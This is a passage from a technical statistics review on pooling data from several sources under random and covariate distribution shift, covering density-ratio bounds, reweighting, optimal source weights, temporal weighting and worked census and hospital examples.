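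Bansak and colleagues allow for booms by modelling the change in P(Y | X) directly. In their model, this change may be correlated across values of X, and P(X) may change in any way. The drawback of this flexibility is that a shift in P(X) no longer indicates how strongly P(Y | X) has shifted.

The requirement of many small cells fails if the population consists of a few large blocks that grow or shrink as a whole. For example, a canton might have ten equally large language communities with the same employment rate. If their sizes fluctuate at random, the mix of languages changes but the employment rate does not, so the covariates would exaggerate the shift in outcomes. With so few terms in the sum, the gaps also need not be normally distributed. The theorem's proof also assumes that m grows with the number of records, so δ² shrinks towards zero. Jeong and Rothenhäusler believe that their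 method is also useful for shifts of a constant size, but they did not prove it.

Weights with infinite variance describe sources that are usually ordinary and occasionally extreme, like a hospital that happens to be near an outbreak. If 1,000 cells have weights drawn from a Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, with exponent 1.5 and mean 1, the largest weight is typically about 40, so a single cell can dominate an average. Neither Var(W) nor δ² exists in this case. An analyst could still calculate an estimate of δ² from a few ordinary sources, but it would be of little use for predicting the next one.

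Jeong and Rothenhäusler acknowledge that their confidence intervals may be too wide or too narrow if a shift affects some parts of the distribution more than others. They suggest extending the model to allow a different shift strength for each part.

### When the target has shifted as well

So far the target has been the fixed distribution around which the sources vary. This suits questions about an overall population, such as all hospitals in a country. It suits predictions for one hospital or for next year less well, because the target is then distorted too. Zhang and Rothenhäusler give the example of a cardiovascular risk model trained on Californian data from 2015 and used in 2025. They treat the target and all the sources as random distortions of one underlying distribution.

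With one source and one target the choice makes little difference, because only the gap between the two matters. Jin and Rothenhäusler, for instance, distort the target around the source and obtain the same form of variance. With several sources it matters a great deal. If W^T is the weight of a cell in the target, the covariance between the gaps of sources k and l becomes

(Σ_kl + Σ_TT − Σ_kT − Σ_lT)/m × Var(f).

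Every pair of gaps shares the term Σ_TT, because every source misses the same distortion of the target. Suppose that the target and K sources shift independently, each with strength δ², and that every source has unlimited records. The average over the sources then misses the target mean with variance

- (δ²/K) Var(f) if the target is fixed;
- (δ² + δ²/K) Var(f) if the target has shifted too.

For a rate near one half and δ² = 0.002, going from one source to 25 reduces the typical error from 2.2 percentage points to 0.4 if the target is fixed. If the target has shifted, the error falls only from 3.2 points to 2.3, and adding more sources cannot bring it below 2.2. Bansak and colleagues find a similar remaining error in their forecasts over time, where the shift between the latest observed period and the period being predicted adds the same error to all three methods they compare.

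For any single target, this remainder looks like a systematic bias, since the estimate from every source is off in the same direction by the same expected amount. The only difference is that the remainder averages to zero over many targets. It is smaller if the sources resemble the target. When every pair of populations has correlation ρ, the limit is (1 − ρ)δ² Var(f). Otherwise, reducing it requires data from the target.

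## Changes in the inputs alone: what a pooled predictor survives

Under pure covariate shift, the true regression function f*(x), which is the average outcome of people with inputs x, is the same in every source and in the target. A pooled predictor can still perform worse on the target, because the target may contain more of the people for whom the predictor was already inaccurate.

### The density-ratio bound

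Let P be the distribution of inputs in the pool, Q their distribution in the target, and ρ(x) the density ratio of target to pool. If ρ(x) is at most M for every x, then any predictor f satisfies

E_Q[(f − f*)²] = E_P[ρ (f − f*)²] ≤ M · E_P[(f − f*)²].

The squared error around the true regression function therefore grows at most M-fold. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) call this the standard bound in *Statistical Learning under Heterogenous Distribution Shift* and warn that it can be too pessimistic. The error grows by the full factor M only if all the predictor's errors occur at inputs where the ratio equals M.

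### Sources inside the pool

Suppose one source supplies a share p of the pooled records. The pool's density at any x is p times that source's density, plus whatever the other sources contribute, so the ratio of the source's density to the pool's never exceeds 1/p. For a source with 2% of the records, this ratio is at most 50, even if an adversary chooses it as the target because the predictor does worst there.

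The same limit follows without densities. The squared error over the pool is the average of the sources' squared errors, weighted by their shares. A source that makes up 2% of the pool can therefore have at most 50 times the average error, because otherwise its contribution alone would exceed the average. For example, if a predictor typically misses the true employment rates by one percentage point over the whole pool, its squared error is 0.0001. Its squared error in the 2% source is then at most 0.005, which corresponds to a typical miss of at most about seven points.

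The actual factor is usually much smaller, because sources have many inputs in common. Let ρⱼ(x) be the ratio of the target to source j alone and pⱼ that source's share. The ratio of the target to the pool is then

ρ(x) = 1 / (p₁/ρ₁(x) + … + p_K/ρ_K(x)),

a formula that Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift*, use with weights that also reflect how noisy each source is. In a pool of equal parts from sites A and B of the employment example, with B as the target, the ratio for people with X = 1 is 1/(0.5/2 + 0.5/1), or about 1.33. The 1/p limit would be 2.

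The averaging argument also limits each source's total loss, however the sources differ, but that limit is nearly useless. If the pooled loss is 0.2, the limit for a source that makes up 2% of the pool is 50 times that, or 10, although squared loss on a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 1. The argument becomes useful when P(Y | X) is the same in every source, because the error around f* can then shrink towards zero as the pool grows, and 50 times a tiny error is still small. In a pool of sites A and C, where P(Y | X) differs, the squared error at each site stays at 0.0025 however many records the analyst collects.

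A target outside the pool has no such protection, unless its inputs resemble a mixture of the sources.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

The error over the pool also fails to shrink to zero if the model is misspecified. Suppose that Y = X² exactly, that the inputs in the pool are uniform on [0, 1], and that an analyst fits a straight line. With unlimited data, the slope of the best line is Cov(X, X²)/Var(X) = (1/12)/(1/12) = 1 and its intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The line x − 1/6 has a mean squared error of 1/180 in the pool. Its error elsewhere depends on where the inputs move:

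| Inputs in the target | Mean squared error of x − 1/6 | Compared with the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 1/180, about 0.0056 | 1 |
| Uniform on [0.9, 1] | 0.015 | 2.7 times |
| All at x = 1 | 1/36, about 0.028 | 5 times |
| All at x = 2 | 4.7 | 845 times |

In the second row the density ratio reaches 10, but the error grows only 2.7-fold, because the line is fairly accurate near x = 0.9. In the third row the ratio is infinite, so the bound gives no limit, but the error is only five times as large because the line is within 1/6 of the curve everywhere on [0, 1]. At x = 2 the data don't limit the error.

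### A correct model, overlap and a bounded ratio

Work on covariate shift often combines three conditions that have different effects. A model is well specified if its class contains f*. The supports overlap if every kind of input in the target also occurs in the pool. A bounded ratio requires overlap and also requires that no kind of input be too rare in the pool relative to the target.

*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) gives an example in which the source and target overlap but the ratio ρ is unbounded. Both input distributions are normal, with variance 0.9 for the source and 1 for the target. The ratio grows without limit as inputs become more extreme, but these inputs are so rare that the average of ρ² over the source is only about 1.006. If the source variance were 0.5 or less, that average would be infinite.

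A simple model that is correct can do without both overlap and a bounded ratio. If the truth really is a straight line, data on [0, 1] determine it at x = 2 as well, though with more uncertainty. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this for models with a fixed number of parameters. In their linear example, the d source inputs are independent standard normals, and the target inputs have mean α and variance σ². The excess risk of an ordinary unweighted fit is then of order

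(‖α‖² + σ²d)/n,

where ‖α‖ is the distance that the mean has moved. With σ² = 1, the density ratio becomes unbounded as soon as the mean moves, but the risk rises only with the square of the distance. They also prove that no other method could improve on the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor.

Flexible models cannot extrapolate in this way. A class that contains x² may also contain functions that equal x² on [0, 1] and take any value at 2, and data on [0, 1] cannot distinguish them. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (Liang, 2022) describes the same limit for linear models whose training inputs vary in only some directions. The data determine the true coefficients in those directions and provide no information about the rest. If every source recorded only 30-year-olds, the pool could not reveal the effect of age. Liang also shows that when an adversary can change only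 the inputs, the true regression function remains the best predictor, although the adversary can make it harder to learn.

### How many records a shift costs

When the model is flexible and well specified and the ratio is bounded, covariate shift has the same effect as having fewer records. Ma and colleagues show this for kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible curve by minimising the squared error plus λ times a measure of the curve's roughness. If the ratio is at most M, n records are as useful as n/M records would be without the shift, apart from logarithmic factors. Their matching lower bound shows that no method can do better for every pair of populations whose ratio is at most M.

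If a source supplies 2% of a pool of 10,000 records, then n/M is 10,000/50, or 200, which is the number of records the source supplied. So under pure covariate shift, the worst-case guarantee for the pooled predictor is about as good as the one for a local predictor. Any overlap with the other sources improves the pooled predictor's guarantee.

The unweighted fit achieves this rate only if the analyst chooses λ to suit the shift. A larger M calls for a smaller λ, because smoothing that does little harm where the pool has many records can do much more harm where it has few. In one standard case the best error is proportional to (M/n)^(2/3), so raising M from 1 to 50 multiplies it by about 14 instead of 50. Ma and colleagues also studied a fit that replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the curve's roughness, which the true curve satisfies. This method does as well as kernel ridge regression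 when there is no covariate shift, but in some cases with covariate shift its error never falls to zero, while that of kernel ridge regression does.

Xu and colleagues extend the theory to neural networks and many sources. Their effective sample size is

n_eff = Σⱼ nⱼ / [(1 + rⱼ) vⱼ],

where nⱼ is the number of records from source j, vⱼ is the variance of its noise, and rⱼ measures how far its inputs depart from the target's (zero if they have the same distribution). Suppose that all noise variances are 1, that 200 records come from a source just like the target, and that 9,800 come from sources with rⱼ = 9. Then n_eff = 200 + 980 = 1,180, almost six times what the first source provides alone. The squared error falls as n_eff to the power −2s/(2s + K), where s is the smoothness of the true function. K is the number of inputs that each of its building blocks combines, which may be far smaller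 than the total number of inputs. They prove that this rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem requires each source to cover all of the target's inputs. A pool in which one hospital treats only children and another treats only adults would not qualify if the target had both. The 1/p limit would still hold for each hospital.

A pretrained model can also predict outcomes for a new task from a few labelled examples, without further training. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) analyses this for a Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, pretrained on many regression tasks. The mixture of tasks shifts after pretraining, and each task may have its own relation between X and Y. The error has two parts. The first grows with the square root of the average squared density ratio between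 the new and old mixtures, but vanishes with enough pretraining and a large enough network. The second depends on how hard the new task is. The closest equivalent in multi-source prediction is a model that has learned from many hospitals and then receives some labelled patients from a new one. The guarantee still requires the new mixture to contain only tasks that could have occurred in pretraining.

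### What reweighting repairs and what it costs

In 2000, Shimodaira proposed reweighting the source data when fitting a model. The weighted error in the source has the same expected value as the ordinary error in the target, so fitting a misspecified model this way gives its best approximation for the target's inputs. In the curve example, suppose the target inputs are uniform on [0.9, 1]. The weights are 10 on that interval and 0 elsewhere, and with unlimited data the fitted line is approximately 1.9x − 0.90. Its mean squared error on the target is below 0.000001, compared with 0.015 for the original line.

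This accuracy has a price, since the weighted fit uses only a tenth of the records. In general, the effective sample size is roughly

n / E_P[ρ(X)²],

which is n/10 here. For site A weighted to resemble site B, the average squared ratio is 0.7 × (0.4/0.7)² + 0.3 × 2², or about 1.43, so 1,000 records are worth about 700. Ma and colleagues obtain a similar cost for flexible models with unbounded ratios, provided that the analyst caps the largest weights.

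If the model is right, reweighting has no benefit. In the linear example of Ge and colleagues with a single input, a line through the origin and noise of variance 1, the expected squared error of the unweighted fit rises from 1/n to 5/n when the target's mean moves from 0 to 2. With exact weights, the error would be about 186/n for large n, because a few records with extreme inputs dominate the fit. In the employment example, reweighting doesn't change a model that estimates a separate rate for each value of X, since people with the same X all receive the same weight.

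Flexible models can be misspecified too, for instance when a smooth model has to approximate a function with a jump. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves that unweighted kernel ridge regression then converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, and that finding the best one for the target inputs requires weighting. The two approximations differ less as the model becomes more flexible. The paper also cites an experiment in which importance weighting affected a deep network's classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes.

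In practice the analyst also has to estimate the weights. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) finds that fast convergence requires a substantially larger sample for estimating the ratio than for the regression that follows. One remedy is to estimate the ratio from a short summary of the inputs, as in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026), but that paper's guarantees assume that the summary keeps all the relevant information.

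*TILT* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) avoids estimating the ratio. It fits the sum of two functions, f + b, to the source data, penalises large values of b at the target's inputs, and predicts with f alone. In effect, this minimises the squared error over the target with weights p(x)/(p(x) + λq(x)), where p and q are the source and target densities and λ sets the strength of the penalty. These weights never exceed 1, so the method remains stable even if the source and target have no inputs in common. But the weight is zero where the source has no data, so the guarantee does not cover the predictor's errors there. In experiments with simulated data and altered photographs, the method did better than both an unweighted fit and exact reweighting.

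### When a worst-case covariate shift matters

An analyst who does not know the target can ask whether any plausible change in the inputs would call for a different predictor. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, treat this as a worst-case problem in which an adversary can only reweight the inputs within limits. They call a predictor a dominant strategy if it is at least as good as every other predictor in the model class under every allowed reweighting. They prove that if one exists, the ordinary unweighted fit is also dominant, given enough data, so no correction for covariate shift is necessary. A well-specified model always has a dominant strategy, and a misspecified model may have one too if the adversary's choices are limited.

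To test this in practice, the analyst can compare the worst-case loss of the unweighted fit with the smallest worst-case loss that any predictor in the class can achieve. In the example with the curve, an adversary who may use any inputs in [0, 1] can raise the squared error of x − 1/6 to 1/36. The best line against this adversary, x − 1/8, misses the curve by at most 1/8, so its worst squared error is 1/64. No line is dominant, because the unweighted fit has a larger worst-case error than x − 1/8 but a smaller error in the pool, about 0.0056 compared with 0.0073.

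Wen and colleagues applied the test to ten real data sets, using linear models and an adversary of moderate strength. They found significant gaps in only two, one on liver disorders and one on cars' fuel consumption. When they replaced the linear models with more flexible ones, neither gap remained significant. Reweighting helped the linear models on these two data sets. On the others it did not significantly improve them, and sometimes it increased the loss. A more flexible model can therefore be an alternative to reweighting.

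The result of the test depends on how much the adversary is allowed to change. Wen and colleagues note that a weak enough adversary would find no problem in any of the data sets, and a strong enough one would find a problem in all of them. The analyst therefore has to decide which changes are plausible, such as a different mix of ages or disease stages.

### Inputs that shift by different amounts

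A single ratio M also ignores which inputs have shifted. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a truth of the form f(X₁) + g(X₂), where f comes from a simpler class of functions than g. A hospital's predictions might depend on age in a simple way and on a scan in a complicated way. Let M₁₂ bound the density ratio for both inputs together and M₂ the ratio for X₂ alone. They show that the error in the target is at most

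2 (M₁₂ × error in the simple part + M₂ × total error),

with both errors measured in the source. (They define the error in the simple part so that it leaves out anything X₂ could make up for.) Suppose that M₁₂ = 50, M₂ = 2, the total error is 0.01 and the error in the simple part is 0.0001. The standard bound is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, and the new one is 2 × (0.005 + 0.02) = 0.05. The improvement arises because the predictor learns the simple part more accurately, so a large shift in age multiplies only a small error. The result assumes that the model is well specified, and it also requires a technical condition on how the two inputs are related.

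Their experiments with neural networks mostly agreed with the theory. For example, they trained a simulated robot arm to push objects, varying both the objects' mass and the damping in the arm's joints. They classified mass as the simpler feature because networks predicted the arm's movements more accurately when only mass varied. Widening the range of masses reduced the arm's success rate less than widening the range of damping. They found the same pattern when classifying photographs of birds, where the background was the simple feature and the type of bird the complex one, but that experiment departs from the theory because the type of bird was also the outcome being predicted.

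### Random and worst-case shifts in the inputs

The curve example also shows that a random covariate shift can change the error much less than an adversarial one that uses the same weights. Suppose we divide [0, 1] into 100 equal intervals and give each a weight of 0.55 or 1.45 with equal chance, as in the earlier construction but for the inputs alone. The mean squared error of the line x − 1/6 in the new source then typically differs from 1/180 by about 5%, and it is about as likely to fall as to rise. If an adversary instead places 1.45 on the 50 intervals where the line is least accurate and 0.55 on the rest, the error rises by about a third.

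With 10,000 intervals, the change in error from a random shift shrinks to about 0.5%, while an adversarial shift can still raise the error by a third. The density ratio is at most about 1.45 in each case, so the standard bound is about the same for these shifts.

A pooled predictor can therefore tolerate a dense random shift in the inputs even if its model is wrong. Overlap is guaranteed, because positive weights never create inputs that the pool lacked, and reweighting the pool towards such a target would mostly fit noise. The analyst does need a reason to believe that the shift is unrelated to the predictor's errors. For a worst-case shift, either the predictor must be accurate at every input the target might contain, or the analyst must know a limit on how common the badly predicted inputs can become.

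## How pooling averages out random shifts

When a random shift changes the outcomes as well as the inputs, every source misrepresents the target slightly, but averaging over sources can cancel part of the error. How much of the error cancels depends on the number of sources, the strength of each shift and whether the sources shifted together.

### Bias that behaves like variance

Suppose a random shift biases a hospital's records, so that they overstate the target's complication rate by two percentage points. Jin and Rothenhäusler point out that such a bias has mean zero over repeated draws of the shift, so it contributes to the expected squared error in the same way as sampling variance. An analyst can therefore reduce it by averaging over sources.

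Pooling is a special case of weighted training. The analyst gives each source k a weight β_k, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the model that minimises

β₁L₁ + … + β_K L_K,

where L_k is the average loss over the records from source k. Ordinary pooling makes each weight proportional to the source's number of records. Jeong and Rothenhäusler study a model with a fixed number of parameters and a smooth loss, trained on sources so large that sampling error is negligible. They prove that the expected excess risk on the target is proportional to

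β′Σβ = Σ₁₁β₁² + Σ₂₂β₂² + … + 2Σ₁₂β₁β₂ + …,

with one term for each source and one for each pair. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the random cell weights that distort the sources. The fitted parameters miss the target's best parameters by a weighted average of the sources' gaps. By the distributional central limit theorem, the variance of this average is proportional to β′Σβ, and the excess risk grows with the square of the miss.

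With a limited number of records n_k from each source and m cells, the risk is proportional to

β′Σβ/m + β₁²/n₁ + … + β_K²/n_K.

We can call this the error factor. A model trained on n target records has an error factor of 1/n, so a pool's effective sample size is the reciprocal of its error factor.

For example, take ten sources with 1,000 records each and a shift strength δ² of 0.004. One source alone has an error factor of 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.005 and is worth 200 target records. If the sources shift independently, equal weights divide the factor by ten, and the pool is worth 2,000 target records. If every pair of shifts has a correlation of 0.5, the shifts contribute 0.004 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.0022 and sampling contributes 0.0001. The pool is then worth only about 435 target records. Larger pools have these effective sample sizes:

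| Pool | Independent shifts | Shifts correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sources, 1,000 records each | 2,000 | 435 |
| 10 sources, 10,000 records each | 2,439 | 452 |
| 100 sources, 1,000 records each | 20,000 | 493 |

Pooling ten times as many independent sources makes the effective sample size ten times as large, while collecting ten times as many records from the same sources helps little. When the sources are correlated, the effective sample size cannot exceed 500, because half of each shift's variance is common to all the sources and does not average out.

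These figures are for a fixed target. If the target has also shifted, the same formula applies with Σ replaced by the covariances of the gaps between the sources and the target.

### Choosing source weights without target outcomes

The best weights minimise the error factor. If the sources shift independently and have many records, each weight is inversely proportional to the source's shift strength. Sources with correlated shifts have to share weight. For example, if three large sources have equally strong shifts, two with a correlation of 0.9 and the third independent, the best weights are about 0.26 for each of the correlated sources and 0.49 for the third. The correlated pair together gets little more weight than the independent source.

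In practice nobody knows Σ, and the target may have no recorded outcomes. However, under the random-shift model β′Σβ governs the gap in the average of every function of the data, including functions of the covariates alone. Jeong and Rothenhäusler therefore choose test functions, such as a person's age or an indicator for one occupation, and look for the weights that best reproduce the target's averages. They minimise the sum, over all test functions, of

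(target average − β₁ × average in source 1 − … − β_K × average in source K)².

This is a linear regression in which each row is a test function instead of a person, and each column is a source. A single test function is not enough to determine useful weights. If one source has two percentage points too many older people and another has four points too few, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 reproduce the target's share exactly, but they may fit every other average badly. With L uncorrelated test functions and K sources, the usual t-tests for the weights have L − K + 1 degrees of freedom, so the precision of the weights depends on the number of test functions. Once sampling error is small, more records from the same sources improve that precision very little.

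In the gene-expression data that motivated the model, the target was the brain cortex and the sources were four other tissues, with 1,000 test functions. The frontal cortex received a weight of 0.78 and the cerebellum 0.17. Two kinds of fat tissue received 0.05 and almost exactly zero, neither significantly different from zero. The estimated weights halved the sum of squared gaps compared with equal weights.

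The gaps that remain after weighting also give a margin of error. If the weighted sources' covariate averages typically differ from the target's by 0.03 standard deviations, a 95% interval for the target's mean outcome extends about 0.06 standard deviations in each direction.

In theory, any test functions with finite variance will work. In practice, Jeong and Rothenhäusler advise choosing functions for which a close match matters, such as covariates known to be related to income when income is the outcome. This advice is sensible because it guards against shifts that are stronger in some directions than in others. It would be unnecessary under a perfectly random shift, since every direction would be equally informative.

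### California, Puerto Rico and a bad source

Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested source weights on American census data. The task was to predict the logarithm of a person's income in a target state, using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The training data came first from California only, and they then added more and more records from Puerto Rico, whose economy, job market and cost of living are very different. They compared three ways of weighting the records:

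- equal weights for all records;
- example-level weights from an estimated density ratio;
- source-level weights, one for California and one for Puerto Rico, which they estimated from the shares of people in about 500 occupations.

With Texas as the target, the first records added from Puerto Rico reduced the error under all three methods. As more were added, the error rose again under equal and example-level weights but stayed low under source-level weights, even when most of the training data came from Puerto Rico. With Washington as the target, the added records increased the error from the start under equal and example-level weights, while the source-level method gave Puerto Rico a weight close to zero. The other target states followed one of these two patterns.

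Example-level weights probably failed because they correct only the mix of inputs. A record from Puerto Rico may closely match one from Texas in age, education and occupation, but its income still reflects Puerto Rican income levels. A source-level weight reduces the influence of every record from a source, which also reduces the effect of the shift that the inputs do not explain.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the random-shift model. Puerto Rico differs from the mainland in persistent ways, and Wang and colleagues had already traced part of the difference in incomes to language. The source-level method worked because Puerto Rico's mix of occupations was also unlike that of the target states. It would not have protected against a source with a similar mix of occupations but much lower wages.

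### Adding one source to some target data

Often an analyst has a few outcomes from the target and many from one other source. Jain, Bansak and colleagues derive the expected excess risk for a model that divides people into fixed groups according to their inputs and predicts the average outcome in each group, like a decision tree whose splits are already settled. Let n_g be the number of target records and n_m the number from the other source. With plain pooling, the expected excess risk is approximately

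[δ² × (n_m/(n_g + n_m))² + 1/(n_g + n_m)] × (number of groups) × (average noise variance).

One term in the brackets is the shift strength times the square of the shifted source's share of the data, and the other is the usual sampling error of the pooled sample. For a model trained on the target records alone, 1/n_g replaces the bracketed expression.

Pooling helps if the brackets are smaller than 1/n_g. Subtracting 1/(n_g + n_m) from both sides gives

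δ² × n_m²/(n_g + n_m)² < n_m/(n_g(n_g + n_m)),

which simplifies to

δ² < 1/n_g + 1/n_m.

The number of groups and the noise cancel, so they affect how much pooling helps or harms but not whether it helps. With 100 target records and 1,000 from the other source, the break-even strength is 0.011.

Instead of pooling, the analyst can weight the two sources optimally. As Zhang and Rothenhäusler show, the other source then counts as 1/(δ² + 1/n_m) target records. The error factors are:

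| Shift strength δ² | Target records only | Plain pooling | Optimal weighting | Optimal weight of the other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0038 | 0.63 |
| 0.011 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0055 | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 0.0100 | 0.0174 | 0.0068 | 0.32 |

Plain pooling halves the error at a strength of 0.005 but raises it by about three quarters at 0.02, because the other source still supplies 91% of the data. Optimal weighting reduces the error in both cases.

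Under plain pooling, a source can increase error because it is too large. At a strength of 0.02, pooling all 1,000 records is worse than using none, but pooling a random 33 of them lowers the error factor to about 0.0088. Discarding most of a source is a crude way to give it less weight.

These figures are averages over many possible shifts, so pooling can do harm even below the break-even strength if a particular source happens to have shifted a lot. At a strength of 0.005, pooling does harm for about one source in seven if the model has a single parameter. With ten groups of equal noise, it does harm for fewer than one in fifty, because the model's excess risk then combines ten nearly independent shifts. The effect of a dense shift is therefore more predictable for a whole model than for any one prediction.

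Optimal weighting also requires a good estimate of δ². If the true δ² is 0.02 but the analyst believes it is zero, the weights they calculate will be those of plain pooling.

### Predicting a source's value before collecting outcomes

Outcomes can be expensive to collect, so it helps to know in advance which source is worth the cost. Zhang and Rothenhäusler propose a data usefulness coefficient, ρ², between 0 and 1. If the analyst adds the new source and weights all the data optimally, the expected excess risk falls to 1 − ρ² times its previous value.

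The coefficient is a squared partial correlation. It measures how closely the gap between the target and the current data matches the gap between the new source and the current data, after allowing for any other sources already in use. When the current data come from the target itself, as in the table above, it simplifies to

ρ² = (1/n_g)/(1/n_g + δ² + 1/n_m).

With 100 target records and 1,000 from the new source, ρ² is 0.63 at a shift strength of 0.005 and 0.32 at 0.02. The error factor therefore falls from 0.0100 to 0.0038 at the weaker shift and to 0.0068 at the stronger one. With several sources, the coefficient also accounts for overlap between them, so a large source with the same distribution as one already in the pool has a coefficient close to zero, even if both resemble the target.

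An analyst can estimate ρ² from covariate averages alone, such as the average age in each population, if there are more covariates than candidate sources. The estimate relies on the random-shift assumption that the analyst can infer from the covariates how strongly the outcomes have shifted.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler also calculate the value of one more record. If the target is fixed and the analyst already has n_m records from a shifted source, the next one adds about

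1/(1 + δ²n_m)²

to the effective sample size. With δ² = 0.005, the first record from the source is worth almost as much as a target record, and the record after the thousandth is worth 1/36 of one. If source records cost a quarter as much as target records, the analyst should stop buying them after 200 and spend the rest of the budget on the target.

Another test of the coefficient used census data and random forests, another method based on many decision trees. Training on thirty records from California gave a mean squared error of 0.73 in predicting log income there. The next step was to add 1,000 records from one of ten other states. The coefficient was higher for New York and New Jersey than for Pennsylvania and Ohio, and adding records from states with higher coefficients generally gave lower errors. For every state, optimal weighting did at least as well on average as plain pooling.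 In a separate test, the target was the whole United States, but records could come from only five states. Sampling in the proportions that the theory recommends did much better than sampling equally from all five states or using only one of them.

Random forests do not satisfy the theorem's conditions, and Zhang and Rothenhäusler warn that the size of the improvement can be hard to predict for such models. The ranking of sources was still accurate in their experiments. They also say that the method can be unstable when samples are small.

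### Weighting past periods

A forecaster can use past years as sources but has no data from the target, which is the next period. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) extends weighted training to this case. The error again comes partly from the shifts and partly from sampling. The part from the shifts now depends on how well a weighted sum of past distortions predicts the next one, so the best source weights depend on how the distortions change over time.

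Three common practices appear as special cases:

- If sampling error dominates, the best choice is to pool all periods in proportion to their records.
- If shifts dominate and each period's distortion is a fraction φ of the previous one plus new noise, the latest period gets a weight of about φ, and the rest is spread evenly over all periods.
- If shifts dominate and the distortions also contain temporary fluctuations, the best weights can decline exponentially with age, again with a small part spread evenly.

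If the correlation φ between consecutive distortions is 0.8, the best forecast of the next distortion lies four fifths of the way from the long-run average to the latest period's distortion. The average over many periods approximates the long-run average. If each distortion has variance v and every period has unlimited records, pooling a long history leaves a mean squared forecast error of about v, using the latest period alone leaves 0.4v, and the best combination leaves 0.36v. With few records per period, the best combination gives more weight to the pooled average.

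The analyst can estimate the weights by treating each past period as a practice target and finding the weights that best predict its averages from the averages of earlier periods. Alternatively, the analyst can assume the weights are a mixture of the even, latest-only and exponential patterns, and choose the mixture by cross-validation.

Jeong and colleagues used this mixture on photographs from American school yearbooks. The task was to predict a person's gender, with photographs from before 1970 for training and later ones for testing. They took networks that other researchers had trained by eleven different methods and fitted a new final stage to each, using weighted periods. Average accuracy rose for ten of the eleven methods, for example from 80.9% to 84.0% for ordinary empirical risk minimisation. It fell from 76.4% to 76.2% for a method that minimises the loss on the worst group. The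 comparison was with the original networks, so some of the gain may come from fitting a new final stage and not from the weights.

They also predicted the next day's volatility for 15 stock market indices, updating the model every week from 2006 to 2012. Their weights gave significantly lower errors than pooling or using only the latest ten weeks, but did not significantly improve on exponential weights. On average, the estimated weights looked exponential, and they suggest that random shifts may explain why exponential weighting works so well in finance. However, they had required the weights to decline with the age of the data and had capped the largest weight based on exponential weights, so some of the resemblance came from these constraints.

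### Augmented inverse distance weighting

Pooling can also help when the goal is the target's mean outcome instead of a predictor. Suppose that a source hospital has recorded covariates and outcomes for n_s patients, while the target hospital has only covariates for n_t patients. The analyst fits a model Q(X) that predicts the outcome in the source. The estimator that Jin and Rothenhäusler call augmented inverse distance weighting is then

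source average of (Y − Q(X)) + α × source average of Q(X) + (1 − α) × target average of Q(X).

The average of Y − Q(X) is an augmentation term that corrects for the model's average error in the source. The rest of the estimate pools predictions from the two hospitals. Setting α = 1 gives the plain average outcome in the source, and setting α = 0 uses only the predictions for the target's patients.

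Both averages of Q estimate the same quantity, the mean prediction over the target population. The source average misses it with variance (1/n_s + δ²) Var(Q), and the target average with variance Var(Q)/n_t. The best α weights the two inversely to their variances:

α = (1/n_t)/(1/n_s + δ² + 1/n_t).

A stronger shift therefore gives the source less weight. If n_s = 1,000, n_t = 200 and δ² = 0.004, the two averages are equally reliable and α is 0.5.

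An analyst can estimate δ² from the covariates. In this example, the mean squared gap between the hospitals' standardised covariate averages should be 0.001 + 0.005 + 0.004 = 0.010. An analyst who observes gaps of this size can subtract the two sampling terms, 0.001 and 0.005, to get an estimate of 0.004 for δ².

A more conventional approach is to reweight individual source patients. Exact covariate balancing chooses weights that make selected averages, such as average age and the share of smokers, equal in the two hospitals. Jin and Rothenhäusler compare their estimator with this method under conditions that favour balancing, where the outcome is a linear function of the balanced covariates plus noise that is equally strong for everyone. They prove that, under a purely random shift, their estimator with the best α never has a larger asymptotic variance than balancing.

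For a numerical comparison, let the outcome have variance 1, of which the covariates explain 0.4, and suppose that the analyst balances 20 covariates with weights that vary as little as possible. The variance of each estimate has three parts:

| Part of the variance | Augmented inverse distance weighting | Exact balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| Sampling noise in the source outcomes | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
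| Random shift in the unexplained part of the outcome | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| Total | 0.0040 | 0.0051 |

The mean prediction has a larger variance under balancing than under pooling, because balancing forces the source to match the 200 target patients, including their sampling error, while pooling uses the information in both samples. Balancing also gives some source patients more weight than others, which amplifies the noise in their outcomes. Neither method can remove the random shift in the part of the outcome that the covariates do not explain.

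In this example, the plain average of the source outcomes has a variance of 0.0050, so exact balancing is slightly worse than no adjustment. Jin and Rothenhäusler describe such reweighting as chasing random fluctuations. The weights reproduce accidental differences between the two sets of patients, and they become more uneven as the analyst balances more covariates. With 100 covariates instead of 20, the variance of the balanced estimate would be about 0.0056.

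The advantage of pooling depends on the shift having no persistent direction. If the model Q is wrong, the estimator is still correct on average over random shifts, but its variance is larger. If the target hospital specialises in older patients, however, the age difference is systematic. With α = 0.5, half of the resulting gap in mean predictions remains in the estimate, whereas reweighting by age would remove it. Jin and Rothenhäusler's hybrid estimator reweights for such systematic differences and pools to reduce the random ones.

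## How a residual correction adapts the pooled predictor to one source

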